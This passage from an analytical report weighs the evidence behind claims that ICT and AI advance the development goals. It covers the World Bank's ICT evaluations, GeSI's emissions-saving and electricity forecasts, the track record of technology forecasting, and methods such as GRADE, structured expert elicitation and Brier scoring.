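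The World Bank had better records, at least of its own projects. In *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011), its Independent Evaluation Group reviewed the Bank's work on ICT from 2003 to 2010. The Bank had done best when it helped governments open their phone markets to competition and supported private mobile companies in difficult countries. Of the projects that tried to bring ICT to poor people or places the market did not serve, only about 30% achieved that objective. Private mobile networks had often reached these people and places first.

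This figure comes from a defined set of projects with stated objectives, so it is much firmer than Heeks's. It is also narrower, because it depends on objectives the projects' designers wrote, and a cautious designer can write easy ones. The two sources still point the same way. They also show that a technology can succeed while most projects that use it fail, since phones transformed poor countries in the same years that many official ICT projects fell short.

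A target-by-target count would miss most of these failures. A partly failed project usually has some benefit to report, and one such report is enough to mark a target as helped. Even if 85% of projects failed wholly or partly, the other 15% could still provide a reported benefit for every target in the table.

Five years after the evaluation, the Bank devoted its annual World Development Report, *Digital Dividends* (2016), to the same question on a larger scale. More households in developing countries had a mobile phone than had electricity or clean water. The report gives many examples of faster growth, new jobs and better services, but concludes that the overall effect had fallen short of expectations and that the benefits were uneven. The Bank attributes this to a lack of "analog complements": rules that let new firms compete, workers with the right skills and governments that answer to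 citizens. For example, a system that records teachers' absences helps only if somebody is willing to discipline the teachers who don't turn up.

### Did ICT drive progress on the earlier goals?

Despite this, a much stronger account of ICT's record still circulates. Gosselink, Brandt and colleagues (2024) write in *AI in Action*, a Google report on AI and the SDGs, that the MDGs "saw considerable progress due to developments in" ICT, and that AI could do the same for the SDGs. In *85% Of United Nations’ Sustainable Goals Not Being Met*, the trade publication The NonProfit Times repeated the claim without checking it.

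Google's only reference for it is a UN news item, *Achieving the sustainable development goals through ICTs*. The item, written shortly before a General Assembly meeting in December 2015, states that ICT "played a critical role in enabling progress" on the MDGs. It cites no study and gives no data on poverty, schooling or disease to support this. The resolution that the General Assembly adopted at that meeting contains nearly the same sentence, so the news item probably took it from a draft.

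The claim therefore goes back to a sentence that diplomats negotiated, but it is stronger than that sentence. It describes progress as "due to" ICT, which leaves very little room for the other causes that the original phrase, a "critical role in enabling" progress, allows.

The news item also misreports a figure, saying that 34% of people in developing countries had internet access in 2013, while the resolution gives 34% as the share of households in 2015. Google's report misstates the number of SDG targets as 179 and credits the UN with the finding that AI could enable 134 of them, though its note correctly names Vinuesa and colleagues. It also says that AI "is driving progress towards all 17 SDGs", but the table it refers to has the column heading "How AI could help".

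A claim with a bad reference can still be true, but ICT can't have been the main cause of the fall in extreme poverty, which was well under way before ICT arrived. The MDGs measured progress from 1990, and the world had halved the rate of extreme poverty by about 2010. Much of the fall was in China, where a large part of it came before most people had a phone. In 2003, only 14% of people in developing countries had a mobile subscription. ICT may have contributed through trade, and evidence from Kenya shows that it could reduce poverty later.

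For some goals, researchers have estimated what caused the progress. In *The Effect of Malaria Control on Plasmodium falciparum in Africa Between 2000 and 2015* (2015), Samir Bhatt and colleagues combined infection surveys with data on where people had received nets, drugs and indoor spraying. They estimated that these measures had prevented 663 million cases of malaria, and that insecticide-treated bed nets accounted for 68% of those cases. The estimate depends on a model, and phones may have helped with distributing the nets. But it accounts for what would have happened without these measures and gives each one's share of the effect, and no comparable estimate supports the claim for ICT.

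A defensible claim is that ICT helped with some of the MDGs in some places, mostly after 2005, and was probably a minor cause of the total progress. That is a weak argument for expecting AI to transform progress toward the SDGs by 2030.

### A table drawn up in 2000

The middle column below is a guess at what a team would have found if it had assessed ICT against the MDGs in 2000, using the methods of the AI study. The guess is based on what governments and agencies were claiming at the time.

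| Aim | Likely reason for a "helped" mark in 2000 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of new technology | Growth of networks | Phones spread faster than expected, the internet more slowly |
| Primary schooling | Computers in schools | In Peru, better computer skills but no better results at school |
| Extreme poverty | Village internet centres and online trade | The best-documented gains came from simple phones, through mobile money and calls between markets |
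| Malaria | Remote diagnosis and health information | Bed nets did most of the work |

The table would have been right about access. It would also have given poverty the right label, but largely for the wrong reason. Someone who trusted that reasoning would have paid for village internet centres, when the useful policy was to let phone companies compete. The table could not have included a study of M-PESA, which did not exist until seven years later.

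The marks for schooling and malaria would have been technically true, since some programs teach and some text messages remind patients to take their pills. But the table would not have helped a minister with a limited budget decide whether to buy laptops, train teachers or hand out nets, because all the cells would have looked alike.

A table of development targets drawn up in 2000 would have been weakest on harms. It would probably have included the gap between people with and without access, which was already a common worry. But UNCTAD found that social media, cloud computing and the analysis of very large datasets had been poorly anticipated even at the summits of 2003 and 2005. By 2015, the General Assembly was expressing concern about harassment, crime and terrorism online, which few people would have included in 2000.

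How far this applies to another technology depends on how many people have to act before the device produces the outcome. A bed net protects whoever sleeps under it, and a vaccine works even if the patient doesn't understand it, so the number delivered is a fair guide to the benefit. A laptop helps only if a teacher has a plan for it and a pupil uses it to study. Most of the social uses of AI in the 2020 study, such as the satellite map of poverty, also depend on what people do with them.

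AI differs from ICT in ways that could help or hurt development. People can use it on phones they already own, so it may reach poor countries much faster than the internet did. It can also do some of the teacher's work that laptops did not do, such as explaining a mistake. This may be why the pupils in Sierra Leone made gains in eight weeks that those in Peru had not made in ten years, although teachers still organised the lessons in Sierra Leone. Where AI speeds up research on something like a vaccine, the result may need few further steps to benefit people, so the laptops are a poor guide to AI's effect there.

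The ICT cases are also few and unusual. Peru, Kerala and Kenya are famous because somebody measured the results and they were clear. For most uses of ICT in most countries, nobody ran a trial or recorded weekly prices, and it is too late to find out what would have happened without the technology.

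## Did dated forecasts of digital technology's effects on energy and climate come true?

Since 2008, the ICT industry has published forecasts of how much its products could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Other researchers have forecast how much electricity those products will use. Most of these forecasts give a number and a date, so they can be checked, unlike a label such as "AI helps with climate action". For example, TechCentral's *Data centres to consume 8% of world's electricity by 2030* (2020) can be compared with the statistics in 2031.

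Even a forecast with a number and a date can be checked only if someone can measure the outcome. Electricity use can be measured fairly well, but prevented emissions can't, because they never happened.

### The industry's 15% and 20%

GeSI's *SMART 2020* (2008), with analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimated that ICT could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 7.8 billion tonnes in 2020, or 15% of the emissions GeSI expected if nothing changed. After an intermediate report in 2012, GeSI's *#SMARTer2030* (2015), produced with the consulting firm Accenture, raised the estimate to 12.1 billion tonnes in 2030, or about 20% of that year's emissions.

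| Report | Forecast year | Possible saving | ICT's own emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 2020 | 7.8 Gt (15%) | 1.43 Gt |
| 2012 | 2020 | 9.1 Gt (16.5%) | 1.27 Gt |
| 2015 | 2030 | 12.1 Gt (20%) | 1.25 Gt |

The saving forecast for 2020 grew by a sixth between 2008 and 2012, even though a third of the time until 2020 had passed. The 20% figure became the best known, and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE was still using it in its *Digital action = Climate action* (2021). GeSI's later report, *Digital with Purpose*, includes a saving of 15% only in its more optimistic scenario.

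All these totals are sums of many small calculations of the same form:

emissions avoided = baseline emissions × saving per user × uptake × (1 − rebound)

The baseline is what emissions would be without the technology. Uptake is the share of possible users who adopt it. Rebound is the part of the saving that people cancel out by consuming more. For example, someone who works from home saves a commute but may make a separate trip to the shops.

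One of the 2008 calculations concerns software that automates industrial processes. GeSI expected industry to use 2,900 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2020 for purposes other than running motors. It assumed that the software would save 15% where factories installed it, and that 33% would do so:

2,900 TWh × 0.15 × 0.33 ≈ 145 TWh

At 0.55 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide per TWh, this comes to about 80 Mt. The table shows the result for other levels of uptake. The last column subtracts a rebound of 10%, the rate that GeSI later considered for manufacturing.

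| Uptake | Electricity saved | Emissions avoided | With 10% rebound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44 TWh | 24 Mt | 22 Mt |
| 20% | 87 TWh | 48 Mt | 43 Mt |
| 33% | 144 TWh | 79 Mt | 71 Mt |
| 60% | 261 TWh | 144 Mt | 129 Mt |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, errors in those terms also multiply. If the saving per factory and the uptake are both half of what GeSI assumed, the result is 20 Mt, a quarter of GeSI's figure. GeSI took its estimates of the effects of such measures from interviews with experts.

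In the 2015 report, many of the uptake rates come from the Hype Cycle, a chart by the research firm Gartner that plots technologies by maturity and public expectations. On this basis, GeSI assumed that the use of online healthcare would rise from 5% in 2015 to 75% in rich countries and 65% elsewhere by 2030. Many of the savings per user are based only on "team analysis". For instance, GeSI assumed that farmers who use digital monitoring to adjust their animals' feed would cut methane from digestion by 65%. That assumption contributes about 0.7 Gt, more than online work, healthcare and learning combined.

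GeSI discussed rebound in both reports but left it out of both headline figures. In 2008, it conceded that the efficiencies "could simply lead to the consumption of more high carbon products", and called for caps on emissions. In 2015, it estimated a rebound of 1.37 Gt but didn't subtract it, because the science was disputed and the earlier reports hadn't subtracted any. The 12.1 Gt saving also includes 1.8 Gt from connecting wind and solar power to the grid, which GeSI acknowledges was already in its baseline. Subtracting both amounts reduces the saving to about 9.1 Gt, or 14%.

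### What reviewers found

Bieser and Hilty (2018), in *Indirect Effects of the Digital Transformation on Environmental Sustainability*, reworked Accenture's Swiss version of the 2015 forecast. They kept the formula, looked for better-supported values in the literature, and left out effects in which ICT played only a minor part. Accenture's figures for ten uses of ICT added up to 15.9 Mt of avoided emissions in 2030. Bieser and Hilty expected 4.0 Mt, with a pessimistic estimate of 1.0 Mt and an optimistic one of 11.3 Mt.

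Most of the difference came from lower uptake and from crediting less to ICT. The Swiss ICT sector would cause about 2.5 Mt of emissions, so in the pessimistic case it would add more than it prevented. The project's own range is also very wide, with the top 11 times the bottom. The project was funded by the environmental group WWF Switzerland and the telecoms company Swisscom, which have different interests in the result.

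Hilty had also worked on a simulation for the European Commission covering 2000 to 2020. Unlike GeSI's formula, it included ways in which ICT raises emissions, for instance by making transport cheaper and so encouraging more of it. In that model, the increases and decreases in EU emissions roughly cancelled out by 2020, so policymakers had a forecast of almost no saving alongside GeSI's forecast of a large one.

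Forecasts can assume too high a saving per user because the figures often come from small trials. Ericsson's *A comparison of smart metering cases* reviews trials of household meters that show people how much energy they are using. The savings ranged from nothing to just over 10%, and trials with fewer participants tended to report larger ones. Ericsson's explanation is that small trials attract enthusiastic volunteers, who may go back to old habits once the novelty wears off. Publication bias would also produce this pattern. Ericsson considers 2% a conservative estimate of the saving, whereas GeSI had assumed 5% in 2008.

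Telecoms companies make similar calculations for their own customers. For 2020, BT reported that its customers had avoided 3.1 times as much as BT emitted, while Deutsche Telekom reported a factor of 7.1 and the Japanese company NTT 10.5, although the three sell much the same services. Bieser, Coroamă and colleagues, in *The greenhouse gas (GHG) reduction potential of ICT*, examined the claims of eight such companies and found that all of them counted only services likely to reduce emissions. A company that sells both video calls and sensors for expanding cattle farms would thus count the emissions avoided through the calls but not those from the additional cattle. The factor also rises when a company cuts its own emissions, even if its customers avoid no more than before.

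Academic papers have some of the same faults. *How realistic are claims about the benefits of using digital technologies* finds that most papers on the subject give too little detail about their scenarios and baselines, which may inflate the claimed benefits. In *Considerations for macro-level studies of ICT´s enablement potential*, Malmodin, Bergmark and colleagues (2014) looked at savings that organisations said they had already achieved, and often found too little information on the data and calculations.

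### Why nobody can measure the saving

By GeSI's figures, emissions in 2020 would have been about 52 Gt without the savings and 44 Gt with them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later put emissions in 2019 at about 59 Gt, though its accounting differs somewhat. Emissions clearly exceeded 44 Gt, but we can't tell from the total whether ICT reduced them. Without ICT, they might have been 67 Gt, which would mean it saved 8 Gt, or 57 Gt, which would mean it added 2 Gt.

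Checking whether these forecasts came true requires knowing what energy use and emissions would have been without the technology. A randomised trial can estimate this for a single product, but not for the internet, which has changed where people live, what they buy and how companies work. Bieser and Hilty point out that it is hard even to imagine a world without the internet.

GeSI had assumed that videoconferencing would replace 30% of business travel by 2020. That year, air passenger traffic fell by about two-thirds and millions of people met by video instead. A coder scoring the forecast could have marked it as achieved, even though the COVID-19 pandemic caused the fall. Video calls made it easier to stop travelling, but there is no obvious rule for deciding how much of the fall to attribute to them.

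GeSI's forecast of ICT's own emissions is easier to check, although later estimates differ. GeSI expected 1.43 Gt in 2020. Jens Malmodin and colleagues later estimated about 0.76 Gt, roughly half as much. However, Bieser, Hintemann and colleagues (2023), in *A review of assessments of the greenhouse gas footprint and abatement potential*, found estimates from 1.5% to 4% of global emissions, or very roughly 0.8 to 2.2 Gt, a range that includes GeSI's forecast. The evidence on savings is weaker still because, according to Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *How information technology impacts the climate* (2023), a summary of the same review, studies calculate large potential savings but not how much ICT has actually avoided.

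### The forecast that ICT would use a fifth of all electricity

Forecasts of ICT's electricity use have mostly erred in the other direction, by being too high. As evidence that AI could hinder the Goals on energy and climate, Vinuesa and colleagues wrote that ICT might need up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2030, "from around 1% today". They cited a 2018 news feature in *Nature* by Nicola Jones, which used projections by Anders Andrae, who worked for the technology company Huawei. Andrae and Tomas Edler had published the best-known version of these projections in 2015, in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*.

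Andrae and Edler had three scenarios for 2030, in which ICT used 8%, 21% or 51% of the world's electricity. The AI study's "up to 20%" treats the middle scenario as an upper limit. Its "1% today" is also wrong, because it covers only data centres. ICT as a whole, including networks and people's own devices, used about 4% in 2020. From that starting point, the forecast rise in ICT's share was fivefold, not twentyfold.

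Andrae was also on the team behind GeSI's 2015 report, which put ICT's share of global emissions in 2030 at just under 2%. Andrae and Edler's paper, published the same year, put it at 23% in the worst case. A footnote in GeSI's report cites the paper as an example of how other assumptions lead to other results.

Some forecasts of digital technology's electricity use have already passed their dates and proved too high. In 2013, Andrae and Peter Corcoran published growth rates that imply 558 TWh for data centres in 2017, or 370 TWh if growth was low. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, estimates only 205 TWh for 2018. McKenzie (2021), in *Powering the beast*, expected the internet to use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025. Data centres used about 485 TWh that year, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge,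 IEA finds* (April 2026). That is less than 2% of the world's electricity, and networks and devices would probably bring the total to 4% or 5%. The Independent reported a study that projected Japan's data centres would use the country's entire electricity supply by 2030 if growth continued, but they still use only a few percent of it.

These forecasters extended a trend in data traffic or a similar measure, and AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) explains that such extrapolations tend to be too high because the measures grow so fast. The result depends heavily on how quickly efficiency improves. Suppose traffic grows by 25% a year for 15 years. Total electricity use rises almost sixfold if the electricity needed per unit of traffic falls by 10% a year, but doesn't change if it falls by 20% a year.

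Koomey reports that computing in data centres, counted in virtual machines, grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level by 2018, while the data centres' electricity use rose by 6%. Electricity use per virtual machine therefore fell by more than 80%.

AI then ended this period of slow growth. Electricity use rose from 205 TWh in 2018 to 485 TWh in 2025, or about 13% a year, compared with less than 1% before. The rate is rough because the two figures come from different teams, but extending the earlier trend would have given only about 215 TWh in 2025.

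In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Andrae and Edler's three scenarios for data centres alone were about 1,100, 3,000 and 7,900 TWh. The IEA's projection is a little below their lowest scenario and a third of their middle one. TechCentral's figure of 8% also looks too high, because 1,000 TWh would be about 3% of world electricity demand.

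The AI study's 20% covers all ICT, so it can't be compared directly with the IEA's 3% for data centres. Networks and devices used perhaps 650 TWh in 2020. If that grows by half by 2030, ICT as a whole, including data centres, would use about 2,000 TWh, or 6% of the world's electricity. The 20% will therefore probably turn out about three times too high, even with the unforeseen boom in AI. In 2020, Andrae had already cut the forecast for data centres to roughly 1,000 TWh. The AI study's mark against clean energy has stayed the same because it contains no number that could be revised.

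### Current claims about AI and emissions

The newest estimates are of the emissions AI could save, and they have the same structure as GeSI's. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that widespread adoption of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 1.4 Gt, or 5%, in 2035. That is several times what it expected data centres to emit. The IEA presented this as a possibility, not a forecast, and warned that rebound effects could reduce the saving. This is more careful than GeSI's treatment, but the estimate still depends on an assumption about uptake.

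In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Nicholas Stern and colleagues gave a higher estimate, that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year by 2035 across the electricity, road vehicle, and meat and dairy sectors. The range is wide mostly because the saving from food depends on how many people switch to alternative proteins that AI helps to develop. AI could well improve the taste and price of these products, but forecasting what billions of people will eat in 2035 mostly means predicting human behaviour. The IEA's figure leaves out farming, which explains part of the gap.

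Companies' claims often rest on less evidence. For *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi checked 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Campaign groups critical of the industry commissioned the work, and a claim without a citation can still be true. But some of the citations give little support. Google and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) have said that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. That figure comes from a 2021 BCG article, which based it on the firm's experience with its clients.

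AI can also raise emissions by making fossil fuels cheaper to extract. *Counting own goals* (2026) criticises an estimate of how much AI could cut emissions for leaving this out. Oil and gas companies rely heavily on digital technology, and their output has nearly doubled since 1990. Digital tools can't have caused all of that growth, and without them some of the same oil might have come from dirtier wells. Still, an estimate that counts AI's help to wind farms but not to oil fields will overstate AI's benefit to the climate.

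### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

Several researchers have scored old forecasts for accuracy. Shannon Fye and colleagues did this for a wide range of technologies in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen but worse at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too early as too late.

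In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti scored forecasts made in the 1990s of military technology in 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, particularly for technologies that gather and process information. This is encouraging for predicting what AI will be able to do, but less relevant to the SDGs, because Kott and Perconti mostly asked whether a technology would exist and work, not whether it would make anyone richer, healthier or safer.

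For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about society from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Events they considered impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time. Whether a technology will reduce poverty is much more like Tetlock's questions than like Kott and Perconti's.

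All this research leaves out forecasts that are too vague to score. Fye and colleagues needed an identifiable event and a date, and recorded how much they had to interpret each forecast to find them. Government documents needed the most interpretation. Tetlock avoided the problem by asking experts to put probabilities on clearly defined outcomes. The accuracy rates therefore cover only forecasts clear enough to score, and vaguer ones might have been more or less accurate. None of the 193 marks in the 2020 AI study would have been specific enough to include.

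Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have instead been too cautious. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, in mid-2022. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored predictions made in 2022 by AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions). An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

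The same exercise included questions on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. By 2024, green hydrogen cost more than they had forecast, and fewer machines were removing carbon dioxide from the air. There were only a few such questions, but the difference makes sense because a company can improve an AI model in its own data centre within months, while a hydrogen plant needs permits, investors and customers. AI's emission savings depend on both kinds of progress, so a forecaster could underestimate progress in AI and still overestimate the savings.

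## What would a more reliable assessment look like?

A team could improve on the 2020 AI assessment by borrowing most of its tools from medicine and risk analysis, where people have long had to make decisions on uncertain evidence. Some of these tools would make the team's marks easier to reproduce, while others would replace the marks with estimates specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Repairs to the search and the coding

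The easiest fix is for the team to publish a plan, called a review protocol, before it starts reading. The protocol lists the databases, search terms and dates, and the rules for including a study. Another team can then repeat the search, and nobody can keep reading about a target until they find something to justify a mark. Reviews of how the Goals interact often lack a protocol. Assubayeva and Marco report in *Methodological approaches on synergies and trade-offs within the 2030 Agenda* (2024) that these reviews tend to mention keywords and databases briefly, without justifying the choice.

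The protocol should also replace the one-study rule. SCORE, a US-funded programme with 865 researchers, tested the credibility of published social and behavioural science. Only about half of the attempted replications succeeded, according to the Population Association of America's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026). A single study is therefore too little evidence for a mark, even though a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong. If the rule required two independent studies, many new subjects would have no mark for a few years, which seems acceptable.

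A thorough search takes time. Rohit Borah and colleagues found in 2017 that registered medical reviews took 67 weeks on average from registration to publication and had about five authors each. Such a review usually covers one narrow question, while the AI study covered 338. A team that searched this thoroughly would have to choose perhaps 20 targets and leave the rest blank.

Two coders should then mark each target separately and publish their level of agreement before they discuss the marks. Readers would learn how much the marks depend on who made them, which the 2020 table can't show. The coders can discuss their disagreements afterwards and publish a final version. This doubles the labour, though a team short of money could have the second person mark only a random fifth of the targets.

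The choice of coders also matters. In both the robotics assessment and the Swiss-funded land-use exercise, most coders were judging their own field or project. People with no stake in the technology have less reason to be generous, but they may miss a weak baseline or leaked test data. One solution is to have engineers judge whether a system does what its makers claim, and have people who evaluate health or poverty programmes judge whether it changed anybody's life.

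### GRADE and evidence gap maps

The A to D grades in the AI study mostly reflect how rigorous and general a reference is. Medical reviewers commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which instead rates how certain they are about the effect on a particular outcome. They base the rating on all the studies of that outcome, and it can be high, moderate, low or very low.

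Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five problems:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that conflict
- evidence about different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question ("indirectness")
- estimates with wide margins of error
- signs of publication bias

They can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

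The rule on indirectness addresses the main weakness of the 2020 marks. The Sierra Leone trial of Gemini would start with a high rating. As evidence on target 4.1, completing school, it would probably lose one level because it measured test scores after eight weeks, and another because its margin of error ran from almost no gain to a large one. It would then be rated low. The satellite map of poverty would get no rating for target 1.1 because its makers did not estimate any effect on poverty.

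GRADE also seems to make raters more consistent. In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues asked 25 raters to give their overall impression of the evidence for 16 medical outcomes and then to apply GRADE. Agreement between two raters rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Asking pairs of raters to reach a consensus did not improve agreement further. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because some of the raters belonged to the group that develops GRADE and everyone used it second, when they already knew the material.

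A serious drawback of using GRADE for technology is that evidence on some of the gravest harms would start at low certainty and often stay there, because researchers can't, for example, randomly assign countries to mass surveillance. Readers would have to remember that low certainty about a harm doesn't mean the harm is small.

An evidence gap map is less ambitious. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds and reviews studies of development programmes, popularised the format. Its rows are interventions, its columns are outcomes, and each cell shows how many studies exist and how good they are. A map for AI might have a row for satellite monitoring, with dozens of studies under "mapping accuracy" and none under "household income". Readers would see at a glance that researchers had tested how accurate the tool was but not whether it raised incomes.

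In a gap map, a target with one paper no longer looks the same as a target with 500. A blank cell is also meaningful, because the map is based on a systematic search. If the 2020 table is best read as a map of the literature, it should have been a gap map. Gap maps require that search and regular updates, however, and a minister could not use one to find out whether AI helps.

A more reliable assessment would include effect sizes, because one severe harm can outweigh several slight benefits, as with the welfare software. Assubayeva and Marco warn that research on the Goals has seldom checked for this. They also report that a score of +1 or +2 on Nilsson's scale means different things to different experts, so natural units such as hectares, deaths or dollars are better. For most targets, nobody has measured AI's effect in any unit, and the only way to get a number soon is to ask people who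 might know.

### Structured elicitation

The 2020 team described its method as expert elicitation and cited *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), by Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University. But Morgan defines the term as seeking carefully reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process, often as probabilities, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides drawn partly from that paper. The 2020 team instead asked whether published evidence existed, which a good literature search could answer.

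Morgan illustrates proper elicitation by asking a colleague who often drives to the airport for the longest time the drive could take. The colleague says 45 minutes. Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer. The colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that ended in a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan then asks about the shortest time and the chances of various times in between. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who begin with it tend to stay too close to it.

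The questioning is necessary because experts are overconfident. Morgan cites 21 studies, covering over 10,000 questions, in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. The true value fell outside them much more than 2% of the time. Even physicists made this mistake with the speed of light. For more than two decades, the margins of error on its recommended value did not include today's value.

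Morgan also insists on stating probabilities as numbers. Members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency differed by a factor of about 10,000 on the lowest probability they would call "likely". In a study of 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed probabilities better than words alone. "Enabler" is vaguer than "likely" because it doesn't refer to a probability.

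To catch evidence that an expert has forgotten, Morgan often brings along a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature. This would suit AI assessments well, because the colleague knows the evidence and has no reputation in the field to protect.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to test how much to trust each expert. Besides the real questions, each expert answers about ten test questions from the same field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke then scores the expert on whether the ranges contain the truth as often as they should, and on how narrow they are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts who score low enough on the first can get no weight.

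Suppose one expert's ranges contain the truth for nine of the ten test questions, and another's for only four. If the second expert's ranges were 90% reliable, they would miss six or more times in only about one of every 7,000 tests of ten questions. The second expert will therefore have little influence on the group's answer, even if they are a famous professor.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies that had used the method since 2006, with 516 experts on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. Only 133 of the experts passed a standard test of accuracy, though most panels had at least one who did. A simple average of ten co-authors' ranges could therefore easily include seven that are badly wrong.

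Cooke and colleagues tested the weights by calculating them from about 80% of the test questions and applying them to the rest. The weighted answers scored better than a simple average in 42 of the 49 studies. They did so because their ranges were narrower, while the simple average was slightly more accurate. These results come from the method's inventor. Weighting also helped much less when a panel had no outstanding expert.

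The method works for policy questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2020) describes a panel that estimated how prices would change under different forms of Brexit. The panel's organiser based the test questions on past price changes. But writing ten good test questions for every target is a lot of work, and may be impossible for a target such as effective institutions.

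The IDEA protocol is simpler. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate:

1. Each person investigates the question and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, along with their confidence in the range.
2. The group sees everybody's answers and discusses the evidence and the meaning of the question.
3. Each person privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

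Unlike the discussions behind the 2020 table, this one doesn't aim at consensus, and the first answers stay on record.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and later compared their estimates with what happened. After discussion, six of the groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' ranges were supposed to contain the true value 80% of the time. They did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after.

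Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict who would be accurate, and peers had not recommended the best performers. Pooling the judgments of all 58 people who finished was no better than pooling those of a typical group of five to nine. So a team assessing AI needs a few varied people for each target more than eminent ones.

The gains from discussion were small, and Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so people might have improved just by thinking again. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) provides similar evidence. Groups predicted whether published findings would replicate. Their predictions became more accurate after they shared information, and matched the best results from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome.

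The evidence is stronger for the broad advice to collect private numerical estimates from several people than for finer details, such as how to combine the answers. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) reports a lack of evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice of method. In most cases, Morgan would show the full range of opinion rather than combine the answers. A careful team could publish both the range and a combined estimate.

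Elicitation can't create knowledge that nobody has. Morgan warns that the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more one should question whether anyone can predict it. Most SDG targets depend on such behavior, and experts' poor record on political questions supports the warning. If nobody can predict the effect on a target, an honest assessment would give a very wide range.

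### From a label to a forecast

To turn a label into a forecast, a team has to name an indicator, a group of countries, a date and a comparison. For "AI helps with target 4.1", it might write:

| Part | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Indicator | Share of pupils with at least minimum proficiency in mathematics (part of indicator 4.1.1) |
| Countries | State schools in five West African countries |
| Date | December 2029 |
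| Comparison | Schools that get an AI tutor against similar schools that get it later |
| Forecast | 40% chance that the share is at least 3 percentage points higher with the tutor |

Without the comparison, a forecaster could get credit for rising scores that were really due to new teachers or free school meals.

Once the date has passed, anyone can score the forecasts. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

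Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five targets an 80% chance of a benefit, and three of the benefits appear. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64:

(3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.28

Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better.

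| Forecasts for the five targets | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 80% for all | 0.28 |
| 50% for all | 0.25 |
| 60% for all | 0.24 |
| 80% for the three successes, 30% for the two failures | 0.06 |

If 60% of cases succeed, giving every case a 60% chance matches the overall rate but is barely better than giving every case 50%. Forecasts improve much more when they distinguish the likely successes from the likely failures, and a minister with a limited budget needs that distinction too. A table that marks 79% of targets as helped does little to provide it.

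The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that a benefit has a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, and worse scores of 0.28 by saying 80% and 0.40 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. An AI enthusiast who exaggerates will on average get a worse score, a penalty that a table of labels doesn't impose.

Five forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster. Even if each target had an 80% chance of success, three or fewer of the five would succeed about 26% of the time by luck. A team would need dozens of forecasts, preferably about unrelated projects.

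### Outcomes in 69 countries

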